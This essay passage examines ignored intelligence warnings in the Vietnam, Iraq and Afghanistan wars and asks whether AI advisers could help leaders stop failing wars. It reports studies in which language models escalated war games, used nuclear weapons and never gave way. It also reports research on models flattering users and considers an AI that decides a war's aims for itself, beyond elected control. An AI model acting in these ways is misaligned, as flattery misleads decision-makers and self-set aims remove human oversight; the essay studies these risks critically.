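The good warnings are easier to pick out in hindsight. American planners also prepared for a mass flight of refugees, chemical attacks and hundreds of burning oil wells, which mostly did not happen. The intelligence agencies were wrong about Iraq's weapons, and they had made serious mistakes about Vietnam too. In December 1967, a few weeks before the Tet Offensive, CIA analysts in Washington dismissed a warning from the agency's Saigon station that a major offensive was coming.

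### Why leaders keep fighting

A leader can have good personal reasons to ignore an accurate forecast. Suppose victory is worth 100 units to a country and another year of war does 30 units of harm. If that year offers a 40 per cent chance of victory, fighting on is worth 40 − 30, or 10 units. If a better forecast puts the chance at 5 per cent, fighting on is worth 5 − 30, or −25 units, and the country should stop. But suppose the president will lose the next election unless he wins the war. If he cares only about the election, he will fight on whichever forecast he is given, because even a 5 per cent chance is better than none. Real presidents care about other things too, and Johnson eventually chose not to run for re-election.

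Agencies have their own reasons to report progress. The pressure that distorted the body count also affected the CIA. The same week Helms sent his sealed study, a CIA team in Saigon gave in to the military's low estimate of enemy strength. According to a colleague, Robert Komer had told the team's leader, George Carver, that the true figure was "beside the point" because a higher one would cause a public disaster. Ford thinks Helms may have wanted to protect his influence on other questions, including whether the bombing worked.

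Officials who disagree about a war's purpose may still agree to fight it. In a 2003 interview, Wolfowitz said the administration had chosen Iraq's weapons as the main public reason for invading because it was the one reason everyone could accept. Officials who compromise in this way can start a war without agreeing on what sort of government should follow.

Leaders then treat the money and lives already lost as a reason to keep fighting. McGeorge Bundy wrote in December 1964, before the first American combat units arrived, that the United States did not intend to "back out of a 10-year-long commitment". Leaving was an option at that stage, and McNamara (1965), in *Robert S. McNamara's Advice to President Johnson in 1965*, listed cutting American losses first among three choices. Lawrence's *Changing Course in Vietnam — or Not* describes the same reluctance in Iraq and Afghanistan, where withdrawing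 would have meant admitting failure after thousands of American deaths.

Advice did help change policy in March 1968. Carver gave a bleak briefing to a group of senior statesmen and then to Johnson, who announced limits on the bombing four days later. William Bundy thought the briefing carried weight because the statesmen knew Carver was usually optimistic. But Tet, growing opposition at home and the statesmen's own change of mind probably mattered more. Much of what Carver told Johnson would have been useful a year earlier, when Johnson was less willing to hear it.

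### What a superhuman adviser could add

A superhuman adviser could make unwelcome forecasts harder to dismiss. It could run a SIGMA game thousands of times with different assumptions, rather than once. LeMay could have doubled the weight given to air power and seen whether Hanoi surrendered in the game. The adviser could also build a record of forecasts, so a president could check whether events it called 70 per cent likely had happened about 70 per cent of the time. But most of those events would be routine, and a good record on them would not guarantee good forecasts of something as rare as a war.

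An AI could also catch false reports of progress quickly. After the Tet Offensive, MACV estimated that 77,000 communist troops had taken part and 38,600 had died. At a standard ratio of 1.5 wounded for each man killed, another 57,900 would have been wounded. That makes 96,500 casualties, 19,500 more than the entire attacking force. CIA analysts spotted the problem within weeks, but the military stood by its estimates of enemy strength. An AI would have found the mistake sooner, but someone would still have had to make MACV correct it.

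An AI might be more valuable for finding settlement terms. In November 1964 William Colby, the CIA's head of operations in the Far East, suggested a peace conference modelled on a recent agreement in Laos. An AI could compare thousands of such proposals and estimate what each side would accept. But no terms would satisfy both sides if Hanoi insisted on eventual unification and Washington on a permanently separate South Vietnam. Even then, an AI might still have helped by showing Washington that it could accept a less ambitious aim.

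Sometimes the best advice would be not to fight, or to stop fighting. SIGAR's conclusion that success in Afghanistan may never have been achievable would have been far more useful in 2002 than in 2025. In *AI Is Being Misunderstood as a Breakthrough in Planning. It's Not*, Denzel (2026) argues that the willingness to say no is now the scarcest resource in a military headquarters.

The military mostly uses AI to produce plans. *The Machine Staff* (Richards and Arrington, 2026) describes a 2025 test at Nellis Air Force Base in which an AI system produced plans in less than a minute, and evaluators rated 97 per cent of them viable. Human planners took about 19 minutes, and 48 per cent of their plans were viable. The vendor had prepared the data beforehand. More importantly, a plan counted as viable if it could work with the available fuel and forces, so the test did not measure whether the operation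 was worth doing. *AI Command and Staff* (Wilcox and Metcalf, 2026) notes that the effect of such systems on how people think and decide is largely unexplored.

### War games with language models

In *Escalation Risks from Language Models in Military and Diplomatic Decision-Making*, Rivera, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) had five language models each run eight imaginary countries to see how they would handle a crisis. All five escalated in ways that were hard to predict, and in rare cases they used nuclear weapons. Lamparth, Ganz, Schneider and colleagues compared models with 214 national security experts in a fictional crisis between the United States and China. The models broadly agreed with the experts but could be more aggressive.

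In *AI Arms and Influence* (2026), Kenneth Payne of King's College London had three newer models, GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash, play 21 games against each other as the leaders of rival nuclear powers. At least one side used tactical nuclear weapons in 95 per cent of the games, and no model ever chose to surrender or fully give way, even when losing badly. These were nuclear crises, not irregular wars, and more capable models have since appeared. Casting a model as a national leader may also lead it to play to win, and it might be more cautious if asked whether to fight at all. Still, a model that never gives way would be a poor adviser to a president who needs to abandon a failing war.

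Models also tend to give people the answers they want to hear. *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models* (Sharma et al., 2023) found that five AI assistants often changed their answers to fit the user's views. Training on human ratings was part of the cause, because people sometimes preferred a well-written answer that agreed with them to a correct one. Cheng and colleagues (2025) found that 11 leading models endorsed users' actions about 50 per cent more often than other people did. Users rated the flattering answers more highly and trusted those models more.

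Developers can train models to flatter less, but a leader could still choose the model he found most agreeable, much as Johnson favoured optimistic advisers. When researchers told the Pentagon official John McNaughton how motivated captured Viet Cong fighters were, he replied that if this was true, "we are fighting on the wrong side". He did not believe them, and he might not have believed an AI that gave him the same evidence.

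### Judgement about ends

In *Strategy and AI, Part I* (Military Strategy Magazine, 2026), M.L.R. Smith, a professor of strategic theory, writes that governments used to need large staffs and years of experience to gather evidence and compare courses of action. Smith argues that as AI makes this work widely available, the judgement that relates means to political ends becomes more important. Smith leaves open whether AI could eventually exercise that judgement itself.

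Gerras and Hill (2025), professors at the US Army War College, think armies should test whether human judgement is better than AI's rather than assume it is. They cite the psychologist Paul Meehl, who found that simple statistical methods matched or beat experts' predictions. Reliable intuition needs a predictable environment, frequent practice and quick feedback, all of which are rare in war. An AI would also get little feedback from real wars, although it could practise in simulations.

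Their evidence is about predictions, which can be checked against what happened. Nobody can check in the same way whether an independent South Vietnam was worth 58,000 American lives. But Johnson's view of its worth depended heavily on a prediction that neighbouring countries would fall to communism if South Vietnam did, and the CIA's analysts predicted better than he did. AI could therefore improve much of what people call judgement about a war's aims, even if it had no special authority on how to weigh the lives lost against them.

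### Advising, persuading or replacing leaders

If AI only advises, a leader can disregard its forecast as easily as Johnson disregarded the CIA's. It would help most when a leader is undecided, as Johnson was in May 1964 when he told McNamara that the government had to do more in Vietnam but that he did not know what. Advice from AI might also be harder to keep secret, because legislators and journalists could ask their own systems the same questions, though without access to classified information. But leaders can disregard public warnings too, as they did General Shinseki's about Iraq.

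An AI that could persuade leaders might overcome some of their reluctance. It could argue for withdrawal in terms a particular president found convincing, and perhaps help him persuade voters to accept it. But AI persuades well even when its facts are wrong, and Amodei's "virtual Bismarck" could also talk a president into a war. A president who could not tell good advice from skilful persuasion would have to trust whoever had trained the system.

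An AI that replaced leaders would have no election to lose and no earlier promises to defend, so it could stop a failing war much sooner. But someone would still have to tell it how much the war's aim was worth. If Johnson had told it never to accept defeat in Vietnam, it might have fought more skilfully and for longer. If it had instead decided for itself what South Vietnam was worth, Americans would have been fighting for an aim that nobody they elected had chosen, and they could not have voted for someone who would end the war.
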